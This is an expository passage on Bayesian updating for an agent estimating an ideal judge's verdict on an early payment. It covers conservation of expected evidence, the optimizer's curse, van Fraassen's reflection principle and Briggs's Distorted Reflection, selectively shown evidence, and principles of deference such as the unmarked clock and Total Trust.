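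Fernandez (2019), in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, states a version that the agent can use without knowing the verdict. The probability the agent expects to give to the true answer never goes down when it observes more data. In the example, this probability is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52 today and 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.64 after the document. *Expect to know better when you know more* proves the improvement separately for each hypothesis that might be true, as in the calculation above.

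The movement can be slow. A reader's comment on *The Principle of Predicted Improvement* analyzes a quantity that goes up or down by one step with equal chances. By the same analysis, if an estimate moves this way in steps of 0.01 until it reaches 0 or 1, someone secretly told that the judge would approve should give the next step a 50.8% chance of being upward from 0.60, and a 55% chance from 0.10.

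A statistician who checks an agent's record using only the cases that the judge approved will find that the estimates rose, even if the agent made no error. The agent could not have picked out those cases in advance.

People can also foresee changes in each other's estimates without knowing the verdict. Suppose Anne starts at 0.30 for the same payment and agrees with the agent about how documents bear on verdicts. She expects the agent's estimate to fall from 0.60 to 0.525, and the agent expects hers to rise from 0.30 to about 0.36. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average. Neither has reasoned badly, though they can't both have started from the true rate. *Information Validates the Prior* proves more generally that, under certain conditions on the evidence, one person expects more informative evidence to bring another's estimate closer to her own starting point.

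However, an agent makes a mistake if it predicts a drift by ignoring something it knows. Demski discusses people who lower their confidence in an unusual view only because they think most people who feel sure of such views are wrong, whatever else they know about how they reached the view. He replies that conservation of expected evidence applies to the details of one's reasoning, and that a broad category may omit the details that matter. If estimates of 0.60 usually fall, but not when the agent has read the client's standing instructions, an agent that has read them should expect no fall. An agent that doesn't know how such cases differ can do no better than rely on the broad record.

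### Other scales

The equality holds for the estimate but generally fails for other numbers calculated from it. If p is the estimate, the odds of approval are p / (1 − p). When p is 0.60, the odds are 1.5 and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 0.405. Log-odds are convenient because a given document changes them by the same amount wherever the agent starts. In the example, a favourable document adds 0.98 and an unfavourable one subtracts 1.25, so the expected change is 0.6 × 0.98 − 0.4 × 1.25, or about +0.09, which brings the expected log-odds after reading to about 0.49.

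An agent that corrected for this by moving its log-odds to 0.49 today would raise its estimate to 0.62 and violate the equality. The plain odds of approval are expected to rise from 1.5 to 2.57, and the odds of disapproval are also expected to rise, from 0.67 to 1.08. Odds have no upper limit, so the cases in which they become large dominate both averages.

Someone who knows the verdict should still expect the odds of the false verdict against the true one to stay the same on average. If the judge would approve, the odds of disapproval average 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.67 after the document, the same as before it. *Expect to know better when you know more* gives the general result that the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds of a false hypothesis against the true one averages exactly 1.

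An agent should also expect to become more certain. It now gives the more likely verdict a probability of 0.60. After reading the document, it will give whichever verdict is then more likely a probability of 0.80 or 0.70, with an average of 0.76. The variance of the verdict is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 now and will average 0.18 after the document. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the later estimate, so the more the agent expects its estimate to move, the more uncertainty it expects to lose.

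Rounding can also create a drift. If the agent answers "yes" whenever its estimate exceeds 0.50, it answers "yes" every time before reading the document and only 60% of the time afterwards. Someone who saw only these answers might think that reading makes the agent more negative, though its estimates do not change on average.

### Choosing later

Now suppose the agent has two possible actions. Each is like the early payment, with an estimate of 0.60 and one unread document, and the two are independent. The agent will read both documents and take the action with the higher estimate. That estimate will be 0.80 unless both documents are unfavourable, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. On average, the better action will stand at

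0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.72.

The agent can foresee this today, although it expects no net change in its estimate for either action. The gain comes from the choice, because the agent will usually drop an action whose document was unfavourable. In Good's argument, the same gain makes free information worth having.

The equality still holds if the agent estimates the right quantity, which is the judge's verdict on "whatever I shall choose." That verdict is uncertain, and the agent's estimate of it should already be 0.72. An agent that says 0.60 because its current estimate for each action is 0.60 fails to account for the better information it will have when it chooses. With three such actions the figure is 0.77, and with many it approaches 0.80, the most that a single document can support.

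The second document has no value in this example. If the agent reads only the document on the first action, it can take that action at 0.80 or switch to the other at 0.60, so its expected estimate is also 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.72.

### Picking the highest of several estimates

The agent in the last example has no reason to expect disappointment. Whichever action it takes, its estimate when it chooses is as likely to be too low as its probabilities imply, and further reading should leave the estimate unchanged on average. This changes when the estimates contain errors that the agent hasn't allowed for.

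Suppose a faultless analysis of the agent's evidence would put two actions at exactly 0.60 each. The agent works in a hurry, and each of its figures is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal chances and independently. Both figures are right on average. The agent picks the action with the higher one, which is 0.70 unless both errors were downward, so the chosen action's figure averages

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65.

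A careful second look will lower the estimate to 0.60. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The paper discusses decision analysts, whose clients might pay $50,000 for estimates that would cost millions to calculate properly.

Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen action, C, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best action, B, and a true value no higher than B's. C's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. Since B's estimate is right on average, C's can't be too low on average. It will be too high on average unless a truly best action is certain to have the highest estimate.

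The bias grows with the number of candidates. If all have the same worth and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three candidates, and by 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the actions reduce the bias, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three actions whose worths are one standard deviation apart, they raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations in 2007, after an error was found in their simulation. Shared errors also reduce the bias. If the agent misjudges two actions by the same amount because it has misread a clause that governs both, the mistake does not affect which one it ranks higher.

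In the two-action example, the rejected action's estimate averages 0.55 and will rise to 0.60. A statistician who rechecked both actions would find no average change, but one who rechecked only the winners would find an average fall of 0.05. The agent knew which action had won, so this fall shows a fault in its estimates, unlike the rise among approved cases.

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the choices need not be bad. The mistake is to take the winning option's estimate at face value. One of his readers was puzzled because the curse seemed to violate the tower property, the rule that today's expectation equals the expected later one. The reader worked out that the payoffs in Gelman's problem are estimated from samples, and the tower property need not hold for a noisy figure that only resembles an expected value.

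Smith and Winkler explain the difference in a passage quoted by a reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The raw figures are unbiased given the true values. But when the agent chooses, it knows the figures but not the true values, so it needs estimates that are unbiased given the figures. They propose treating each figure as evidence and using Bayes' rule to combine it with the agent's prior beliefs about such actions.

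For example, suppose half of all actions of this kind are worth 0.50 and half 0.70, and the hurried figure is again 0.1 too high or too low. A figure of 0.80 can only come from an action worth 0.70, so the agent should correct it to 0.70. Similarly, it should correct 0.40 to 0.50, but leave 0.60 unchanged because that figure could have come from either kind. With two such actions, the higher raw figure averages 0.675. The higher corrected figure averages about 0.64, which is also the average true worth of the action it belongs to.

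The correction can also change the decision. If a thorough analysis puts a third action at exactly 0.75, the agent should prefer it to one that a hurried analysis puts at 0.80. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing by corrected figures gives results at least as good, on average, as choosing by uncorrected ones.

All this depends on the agent's prior beliefs about the actions, and Ben-Haim asks where those beliefs come from. If they are wrong, the agent may be disappointed despite expecting not to be. The agent can avoid relying on a prior by making two independent estimates of each action, using one to choose an action and reporting the other. The reported estimate then has no upward bias, but the agent has used only half its information to choose. Hado van Hasselt used this idea in Double Q-learning, a method for training a system by trial and error,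 where a single set of estimates would tend to overrate the best-looking next action. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops estimators and confidence intervals that account directly for the selection.

An agent can also select among its own successive estimates. Suppose it reads two documents on the early payment and reports the highest estimate it held, including the initial 0.60. The reported estimate averages 0.77. Stopping early does not raise the average. If the agent stops when the first document raises its estimate to 0.80, and otherwise reads the second, its final estimate still averages 0.60, because it decides whether to stop without knowing what the second document says.

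### A test for foreseeable changes

Someone who expects an estimate to change can check four things before calling it a fault.

- The two figures should be estimates of the same quantity. The verdict on paying early is a different quantity from the verdict on whatever the agent ends up doing.
- They should be on the same scale, and it should be the scale of the verdict itself, not log-odds, certainty or yes-or-no answers.
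- The average should cover every outcome the agent thought possible, including finding nothing, weighted by the probabilities it had at the time.
- Nobody should have selected the figures for being high, or the cases for how they turned out.

Suppose an agent estimates an ideal judge's verdict on a payment at 0.60 on Monday and expects to estimate it at 0.66 on Friday, averaging over everything it might read in between. The expected rise passes all four checks. The agent should either raise Monday's estimate or work out why it doesn't trust Friday's.

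## When should an agent not defer to its later estimate?

An agent that expects its estimate to rise from 0.60 on Monday to 0.66 on Friday may be right to stay at 0.60, for example if it expects to be drunk on Friday. Philosophers have described many such cases since van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle. In some, the later self has lost information that the present self has. In others, it has all the information but draws the wrong conclusion. A written record would help an agent that will forget something, but not one that will misread the record.

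### Later selves that reason badly

David Christensen's example from 1991 concerns a drug called LSQ, which *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes as making people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under reflection, someone who is certain that they will take LSQ tomorrow should be 99% confident today that they can fly. Tomorrow they will still remember everything they know today about arms and gravity, but the drug will make them form their estimate badly.

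Homer's Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, takes him to believe that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, and to expect that during the song he will think it leads to peace and happiness. The later Ulysses will be better informed in one respect, because he will have heard the song, but he will reason badly about where to steer. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives an everyday version about drinking and driving, in which it seems right to discount in advance any opinions one will form while drunk. A milder case would be a language model whose estimate moves because a user has been insistent for a long time, not because of anything the user has shown it.

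### Later selves that know less

In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti tonight and are certain of it. A year from now you will have forgotten this meal but will remember that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.10. That will be the right credence for someone who knows only how often you eat spaghetti. But you know more tonight, so you should ignore the later estimate.

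After forgetting, an agent that finds its earlier credence written in an old notebook should normally go back to it. Spohn adds a backward-looking counterpart to the reflection principle to cover forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

An agent can become worse informed without forgetting anything. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. You are on the mountain path and can see where you are. When you arrive, your memories will be genuine, but you would have had the same memories after a sea journey, so your credence that you came by the mountains will fall to 1/2. That credence will be reasonable given what you can tell then, but you know more now.

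Losing track of the time can have a similar effect. Suppose the client in the early payment case will send an objection at exactly noon if he has one, and that the judge would disapprove of the payment only if he objects. At nine o'clock the agent's estimate is 0.60. It has no clock, and it knows that by half past eleven it will think noon is as likely as not to have passed. No message will have arrived by then. The agent will reason that silence was certain if the judge would approve and had a probability of 0.5 if not, and its estimate will be

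0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75.

At nine, the agent can be sure that its estimate will rise, whatever the client thinks of the payment. If the agent had a clock, its estimate would stay at 0.60 until noon.

### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen defended his principle against these cases without adding exceptions to it. He began from a more general requirement, that a present opinion must lie within the range of opinions the agent thinks it may later hold. His example is a weather forecaster who, at 6 p.m., announces a 50% chance of rain, though his own manual for overnight updates leads to a figure below 20% at 8 a.m. whatever data come in. He can't present the evening figure as his best estimate of the morning one, and this is enough to show that something is wrong, even if nobody offers him a bet.

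This looks weaker than the original principle, because it seems to allow any estimate between 0.30 and 0.80 before the agent reads the document. But van Fraassen applies the requirement to estimates of every quantity, including the following one. Suppose the agent will buy a ticket on A tomorrow at its own credence in A, but only if that credence is r. Its gain is 1 − r if A is true, −r if A is false, and 0 if it doesn't buy. Whatever credence the agent has tomorrow, it will then expect a gain of zero. Zero is therefore the only value in the range, and the agent must expect a gain of zero today, which it does only if

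P_0(A and P_1(A) = r) = r × P_0(P_1(A) = r).

Dividing by the probability on the right gives the original reflection principle. The derivation assumes precise credences and an agent that will know its own opinion tomorrow.

Van Fraassen then answers every supposed counterexample with a dilemma. If the agent will still be in control of its opinions, it should commit now to changing them only in ways it endorses. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that he himself will have this deficiency for five years. Now that the scientist knows about the effect, he should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than predict his conversion as he might predict grey hair. People who forecast rain from the pain in their chilblains already do something like this. When the condition gets worse, they wait for more pain before they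 predict rain.

Van Fraassen holds that if the agent will have lost control, whatever it utters then will not be its opinion, any more than talking in one's sleep is. The principle then doesn't apply, just as it doesn't apply after the agent's death. He treats forgetting separately. He thinks that a year from now, one should have a view about how often one ate a certain food, but no view about whether one ate it on a particular day. An opinion that vague is compatible with any credence today.

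Under the dilemma, Ulysses should ignore what he will think during the song, as van Fraassen's critics also say. Richard Jeffrey had proposed restricting the principle to changes of mind that the agent considers reasonable, and in practice the two positions differ mainly in whether the later figure counts as an opinion. An agent that logs its estimates can't solve the problem by refusing to call the later figure an opinion, because 0.99 will still be in the log and somebody may act on it.

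The answer about forgetting is less convincing. Someone who ate spaghetti one night in ten can reasonably estimate a 10% chance that they ate it on any given night, and an agent that must act on an estimate can't decline to have one. The commitment to good reasoning is also only as reliable as the agent that makes it. If an agent overreacted to the last fifty favourable documents, that is evidence it will overreact to the next one, however sincerely it resolves not to.

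Van Fraassen allows an agent to expect to make mistakes, as long as it can't foresee their direction. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock based their 1994 analysis on such an agent, whom they called Rational Joe. Joe sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates what his evidence supports, but he corrects any error he notices and expects the two kinds to balance. On their account, reflection describes Joe correctly, and we should follow it to the extent that we resemble him.

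Suppose Joe reads the document on the early payment, and his estimate afterwards is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low. He will end at 0.90 or 0.70 after a favourable document and at 0.40 or 0.20 after an unfavourable one. His expected later estimate is still 0.60. But if he learned today that he would end at 0.90, he should raise his estimate only to 0.80, because 0.90 can only come from an overestimate. His errors would have to cancel at each later value separately for him to satisfy van Fraassen's conditional principle as well as the averaged equality.

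Briggs objects that most of us are not like Joe, and that copying him would be like copying angels who never apologize because they never do wrong. An agent also violates reflection by giving some probability to a future mistake, even if the mistake never happens, and admitting that one is fallible does not seem irrational.

### Briggs's conditions and formula

Briggs instead asks what an agent must believe about its later self for reflection to follow from probability theory. Besides knowing its own credences and the partition of things it might learn, the agent needs to be certain of two things:

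- After learning any item B on the list, its credence in A will be its present P_0(A | B).
- If it becomes certain of B, then B is true.

Under these conditions van Fraassen's principle follows from the probability axioms, and Briggs calls this restricted version Qualified Reflection. The LSQ case violates the condition about responding to evidence if the drug makes people leap to a conclusion, and the condition that the evidence be true if the drug makes them hallucinate evidence for flight. Talbott's and Arntzenius's cases violate the condition about responding to evidence, because the agent later fails to take into account, or doubts, something they now know.

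Hardly anyone is certain of their own future rationality, so Briggs adds a formula for agents that come close. Let W be a possible finding together with the fact that the later credence in A is r. The distortion at r is the average amount by which r exceeds what the finding supports:

D_r = Σ P_0(W | P_1(A) = r) × (r − P_0(A | W)).

The agent should then subtract the distortion:

P_0(A | P_1(A) = r) = r − D_r.

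Briggs calls this Distorted Reflection. When D_r is zero, it is van Fraassen's principle. If both sides are multiplied by the probability of reaching r and added up over all the values of r, the result is

E_0[P_1(A)] − P_0(A) = Σ P_0(P_1(A) = r) × D_r.

The change an agent foresees in its estimate is therefore the average distortion it foresees. In the earlier example, the agent fears it will overreact to a favourable document and go to 0.90 instead of 0.80, a distortion of 0.10. If the document is unfavourable, the agent will go to 0.30 with no distortion. The document is favourable with probability 0.6, so the average distortion is 0.06. This accounts for the whole expected rise from 0.60 on Monday to 0.66 on Friday, so the agent should stay at 0.60.

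The formula also covers cases in which a suspect belief might be correct. In one of Briggs's versions of the drug example, God might announce that you can fly, which would justify a credence of 0.99 that you can. The drug, LSQ, would make you believe this had happened whether or not it had. Without the announcement, your credence that you can fly should be 0.001. Suppose the announcement has a probability of 0.001 and you have an even chance of taking the drug. Then, supposing your credence tomorrow will be 0.99, your credence today should be about 0.003. If you were certain to avoid the drug, it should be 0.99 on the same supposition.

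Distortions can be serious even when they cancel in the average. Maher's magician, Persi, is 90% likely to know how a fair coin landed and otherwise guesses, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, heads is only 95% likely, so your later credence of 1 is too high by 0.05. If he is equally persuasive about tails, your expected later credence in heads is 0.50, the same as today's, so the average change in your credence does not reveal your overconfidence.

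A change that carries no information about the verdict can pass the same test. Suppose a pill sets your estimate of the payment to 0.80 with probability 0.6 and to 0.30 with probability 0.4, whatever the judge would decide. The average is 0.60, as it was for the document. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a shift from present credences to a set of possible later ones can be modelled as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection connects them. So a shift can be modelled as learning even when, as with the pill, the agent has learned nothing about the verdict. An agent that knew how the pill worked would still estimate 0.60 if it supposed either result.

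Briggs does not excuse every apparent counterexample. In a case Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist in a small town has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs holds that the scientist must lower her credence now, before the evidence against her hypothesis arrives, if she expects the later doubt to be justified. This seems right, because her colleagues' failures are evidence she already has. If she gives herself an 80% chance of ending at 0.01, her credence today can be at most 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208, even if she is certain to end at 1 otherwise.

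### What the Dutch book shows

An agent that violates reflection is open to a Dutch book even when it is right to distrust its later self. Christensen concluded that credences held at different times needn't fit together at all, and Hedden's view that one's later self is like another person suggests the same. Briggs disagrees, because an agent can't plan or draw inferences over time if its earlier and later selves agree no more than two strangers do. Briggs argues that a Dutch book against an agent that doesn't conditionalize reveals incoherence, while one against an agent that violates reflection reveals only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's credences are or will be incoherent.

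Believing both that it will rain and that it won't is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Believing that you hold both beliefs is odd, but you could be right, and you might have good evidence for it. To tell the two kinds of fault apart, Briggs holds the agent's bets fixed and checks whether they would lose in every possible situation, including those in which the agent has different beliefs. If they would, the agent is incoherent.

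Take an agent that gives A a probability of 0.80 if the document is favourable but will in fact go to 0.90. A trader can arrange the following deals, each fair by the agent's lights when it makes them:

- The agent sells a ticket on A for 0.80, and the sale lapses if the document is unfavourable.
- It takes a side bet that pays it 0.04 if the document is favourable and costs it 0.06 if not.
- If the document is favourable, it buys the ticket back for 0.90.

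The agent loses 0.06 either way, which equals its average distortion. Whether the sale lapses depends on the document, and Briggs assumes that the agent can't be wrong about what it has learned. The agent therefore loses on the bets in every situation compatible with its evidence, whatever it believes in that situation.

In van Fraassen's Dutch book, the sale depends on R, the proposition that the agent's credence in A will be 0.8 tomorrow. If R is false, the agent makes only the conditional sale at 0.6 and the side bet, and loses 0.1. But, as in Rescorla's objection, the same two deals would have earned it 0.7 in a situation where R was true and the judge would disapprove. According to Briggs, the loss is certain only because of what the agent actually believes tomorrow.

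Briggs concludes that self-doubt need not be a fault. An agent that might be given LSQ by force should doubt its later judgement, even though it should expect the losses. It would be at fault if it could avoid the incoherence and had no good reason to accept it, but did nothing.

### Evidence that somebody has selected

Someone can distort an agent's later estimate by choosing which true documents to show it, even if the agent is not drugged and forgets nothing. Suppose an advocate for the early payment has the unread document and shows it to the agent only if it is favourable. A naive agent raises its estimate to 0.80 if it sees the document and otherwise stays at 0.60, because it thinks it has learned nothing. An agent that knows the advocate's rule concludes that the document is unfavourable if the advocate doesn't show it.

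| | Favourable, so shown (probability 0.60) | Unfavourable, so withheld (probability 0.40) | Expected later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive reader | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Reader who knows the rule | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both readers understand the document equally well, and the naive reader's 0.80 is correct. That reader's mistake is to stay at 0.60 when the evidence supports 0.30. This error of 0.30 occurs with probability 0.40, so it accounts for the whole expected rise of 0.12. An opponent of the payment who showed only an unfavourable document would lower the naive reader's average estimate to 0.48. The mistaken estimate in the table satisfies van Fraassen's range requirement, applied to the verdict alone, because 0.60 lies within the range from 0.60 to 0.80.

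A reader may be unsure whether the advocate has the document. If the chance that he does is even, his silence should lower the estimate only to about 0.51, since he might have had nothing to show. The expected later estimate is again 0.60.

An advocate can also mislead by having more documents to choose from. Suppose he has ten, each as informative as the original and independent given the verdict, and he shows one favourable document if there is any. He will almost certainly find one even if the judge would disapprove, so seeing it should raise the estimate only to about 0.61, but the naive reader raises it to 0.80.

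A later estimate can be more accurate than the present one even when its drift is foreseeable. With a single document, the naive reader's average squared error falls from 0.24 to about 0.22, because it responds correctly when the advocate shows it something. With ten documents, the error rises to about 0.28, so the naive reader would do better to ignore the advocate. In both cases, an agent that knows the advocate's rule can do better than the naive reader by correcting the later estimate for the distortion.

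Learning more facts may not bring an agent closer to the verdict of an ideal judge, who has all the relevant facts, if somebody else chooses which facts the agent learns and the agent ignores how they were chosen. An agent should defer to its later estimate of the verdict only if its evidence is sound, including its evidence about why it saw what it saw, and it responds to that evidence soundly. If it doubts either condition, it should defer to the estimate it would reach by conditionalizing on true evidence, which is the estimate Briggs's correction targets.

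This correction relies on the agent's present views about what supports what, which may be wrong. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at a university where every professor believes that people may choose their beliefs. He expects that enrolling would make him 90% confident that God exists. If the university will corrupt his standards, he should disregard the later credence. If it will teach him to notice a kind of evidence he now misses, he should defer to it. Briggs's conditions can accommodate some versions of the second case, but not one in which he learns to reject conditionalization. An agent with a crude theory of what the ideal judge cares about faces the same difficulty. It may count a wiser later self as distorted, and D_r can't correct for this because the agent calculates it from the same crude theory.

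### Possibilities the agent could not have described

Briggs's formula also requires the agent to have a present credence in the verdict given each thing it might learn. Suppose the client's file contains a deed showing that the money belongs to a third person, and the agent had never considered that anyone but the client might own it. The agent had no credence in this possibility and no estimate of the verdict given it, so it had no earlier expectation covering such discoveries to compare with its new estimate. It could have given "something I haven't thought of" a probability of, for example, 0.1, and estimated the verdict at 0.42 in that case and 0.62 otherwise, which averages 0.60. Skyrms's black-box learning goes a little further, because the agent at least has credences about which number it will reach. But it can't check whether the unknown discovery will justify that number, so it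 has to rely on what it knows about how it changes its mind.

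## What if the ideal judge is itself uncertain?

The ideal judge knows every relevant fact, so its verdict on the early payment is either 1 or 0. An agent might instead have to rely on a rational judge, who reasons without mistakes but has only limited evidence, such as the documents in the client's file. The rational judge can't always tell what the ideal judge would say. If A is the proposition that the ideal judge would approve of the payment, the rational judge gives A some probability Q(A), which the agent may not know and has to estimate.

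Q(A) is a definite number, as V is, so conservation of expected evidence applies to it too. The agent's present estimate of Q(A) should equal its expected later estimate. But the agent also needs a reason to treat Q(A) as a guide to A. The ideal judge's credence is a reliable guide because it is 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false. The rational judge's credence could in principle be high exactly when A is false, and then an agent that acted on its prediction of that credence would do worse as the prediction became more accurate.

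### Experts and gurus

An agent treats Q as an expert about A if

P(A | Q(A) = x) = x

for every value x that it thinks possible. The term comes from Gaifman (2016), in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper first published in 1986. Van Fraassen's reflection principle has the same form, with the agent's later self as the expert, though Spohn argues that his own generalization of it is not a special case of deference to experts.

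Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that someone who defers to a weather forecaster defers both to her information and to the way she reasons from it. If she is drunk, she may have all the data and still draw the wrong conclusion. If you have secretly been seeding the clouds, she may reason perfectly and still put the chance of rain at only 5%, because she doesn't know about the seeding. You should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

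P(A | the judge's credences are Q) = Q(A | X),

where X is whatever the agent knows and the judge doesn't. Suppose the rational judge has read an unfavourable document about the early payment and gives A a probability of 0.30. The agent has also taken a phone call from the client, of a kind that is four times as likely if A is true, whatever the document says. The call multiplies the odds of A by 4, from 0.43 to 1.71, so the agent's estimate should be 0.63.

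Elga uses the same rule for an agent that expects to forget something. If the agent will lose track of the time, Elga adds the time to X. In the earlier example of the client who might object at noon, the agent should therefore match the 0.60 it would hold if it knew the time, not the 0.75 it will hold without a clock.

If the rational judge starts from the agent's own credences and conditionalizes on further documents, the agent can prove that the judge is an expert, just as it can for its own later estimates. There is no such proof for a judge who only reasons better from the same documents. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, uses examples to argue for deferring to that kind of judge. In one, a bettor studies a lot of racing data and gives a horse a 0.40 chance of a paying place. A trustworthy oracle then tells him that the data support 0.70. He has learned nothing new about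 the horse, but he should move to about 0.70. In another, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airstrip, then notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At that altitude, lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement without her noticing. The altitude isn't evidence about the fuel, but she should become less confident in her calculation.

Christensen's principle of Rational Reflection covers both cases. A person's credence in A, on the supposition that n is the rational credence in A given their evidence, should be n.

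### The unmarked clock

Christensen found a problem for the principle in an example adapted from Timothy Williamson, and *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga 2013) proposed a solution. In the example, an unmarked clock has a single minute hand, which jumps between 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can't tell exactly where the hand points. In a simplified version, when the hand is at n, the ideal response is to give a credence of 1/3 to each of n − 1, n and n + 1. The viewer knows this rule and responds ideally.

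Suppose the hand is at 20. The viewer gives 1/3 each to 19, 20 and 21, and so thinks the ideal credences might be centred on any of the three. If the viewer then learns that they are centred on 20, the viewer should become certain that the hand is at 20, because those credences are ideal only when the hand is there. But Rational Reflection requires a credence of only 1/3.

The averages don't match either. The viewer is certain that the hand is somewhere from 19 to 21. The ideal credence in that range is 1 if the hand is at 20, but only 2/3 if it is at 19 or 21. The viewer therefore expects the ideal credence to be (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 7/9. So someone who has responded perfectly to the clock thinks their confidence is probably too high and can't be too low.

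Elga shows that the conflict doesn't depend on clocks. He states Rational Reflection for a whole set of credences:

P(A | Q is ideal) = Q(A).

The principle has to hold for every proposition, including "Q is ideal", for which the left side is 1. Q must therefore assign probability 1 to "Q is ideal", so an agent can follow the principle only if every judge it might defer to is certain of being ideal. Elga thinks requiring this would be desperate. In his version of the pilot example, ground control warns a pilot that there is a 99% chance his air will soon be short of oxygen. By luck the air stays normal and he keeps reasoning perfectly, but he would be overconfident if he were sure that his reasoning was perfect.

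McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents are subject to random errors but not systematic ones, and that Christensen and Elga ignore this. If he is right, the credences they describe may not be the ideal response to the clock. But this wouldn't rescue Rational Reflection, because Elga's proof requires only an ideal judge who isn't certain of being ideal.

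Christensen suggests that the viewer may be unable to satisfy every rational ideal at once. He also considers restricting the principle, but finds it hard to say why, since the ideal credences are supposed to take account of all the evidence already. Elga's answer is that they leave out the information that they are ideal. One should add it before adopting them:

P(A | Q is ideal) = Q(A | Q is ideal).

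Elga calls this New Rational Reflection. It treats the judge as a guru, with "Q is ideal" as the extra information. It gives the right result for the clock, because a viewer whose credences are centred on 20 would become certain of 20 on learning that those credences were ideal.

The new principle doesn't justify ordinary overconfidence. Elga's Pangloss is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, although he thinks the rational credence is equally likely to be 99% or 66%. For his credence to average 99%, he must be at least 98% confident of success even on the supposition that the rational credence is 66%, which would be absurd for peace talks. The clock viewer, however, has good reason to be more confident than the supposed ideal credence. As far as the viewer knows, the ideal credence that the hand is in the range from 19 to 21 can be 2/3 only if the hand is at 19 or 21. Both positions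 are in the range, so on that supposition the viewer should be certain that the hand is in the range.

### Right on average and wrong every time

An agent that hasn't seen the clock gives each of the 60 positions the same probability. It wants to know whether the hand is at an even number, and it can ask the ideal viewer. If the hand is at 20, the viewer divides its credence equally among 19, 20 and 21, so it gives "even" a credence of 1/3. If the hand is at 21, the viewer divides its credence equally among 20, 21 and 22, so "even" gets 2/3. Wherever the hand is, the viewer thinks the false answer is twice as likely as the true one.

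But the equality of averages holds. The agent's credence in "even" is 1/2, and its expected value for the viewer's credence is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/2. The averages also match for every other proposition about the hand. The agent satisfies New Rational Reflection too, because on the supposition that the ideal credences are centred on 20, it is certain that the hand is at 20, and the viewer would be certain of this on the same supposition.

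An agent that acts on the viewer's credence does badly. Suppose it can choose between 0.50 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if the position is even. The viewer's credence favours the ticket only when the position is odd, so the agent takes the ticket only when it pays nothing. The agent averages 0.25, when it could have had 0.50 by ignoring the viewer.

The agent wouldn't find this fault by checking its estimates for drift. When it learns what the viewer thinks, its estimate of the viewer's credence moves from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, so the expected change is zero. If the agent knows how the viewer responds to the clock, it can reverse the viewer's answers. But to adopt the viewer's number unchanged, it needs to trust the viewer as well as have unpredictable revisions.

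### Total Trust

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain deference in terms of decisions. On their account, an agent defers to a judge if, for any decision, it would rather have the judge's credences settle the matter than its own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Write E_Q[X] for the judge's expected value of a quantity X. For every X and every number t that the judge's estimate might reach, the agent must satisfy

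E[X | E_Q[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

In words, if the agent supposes that the judge's estimate of X is at least t, the agent's own estimate of X is also at least t. It follows that the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". The clock viewer fails this test. Let X be 1 when the position is even and 0 when it is odd. If the agent supposes that the viewer's estimate of X is at least 2/3, the agent's own estimate is 0.

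The condition says "at least", so it allows for judges who are unsure what their own estimates are. A judge might not know that its estimate is high, but learning this would plausibly only raise the estimate, keeping it above t. Logical inductors, which model reasoners with limited computing time, trust their own later estimates in a similar way.

The link to decisions is easiest to see with two options. Let X be the first option's payoff minus the second's. The judge chooses the first option if E_Q[X] is at least 0. By Total Trust, the agent's estimate of X given that E_Q[X] is at least 0 is also at least 0, so the agent doesn't expect to lose by going along with the choice. Now suppose Total Trust fails, so that the agent's estimate of X is below t when the judge's is at least t. If the choice is then between X and a fixed amount slightly below t, the agent will expect the judge to choose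 badly. The choice between the ticket and 0.50 is an example. Dorst and colleagues extend the proof to any finite number of options.

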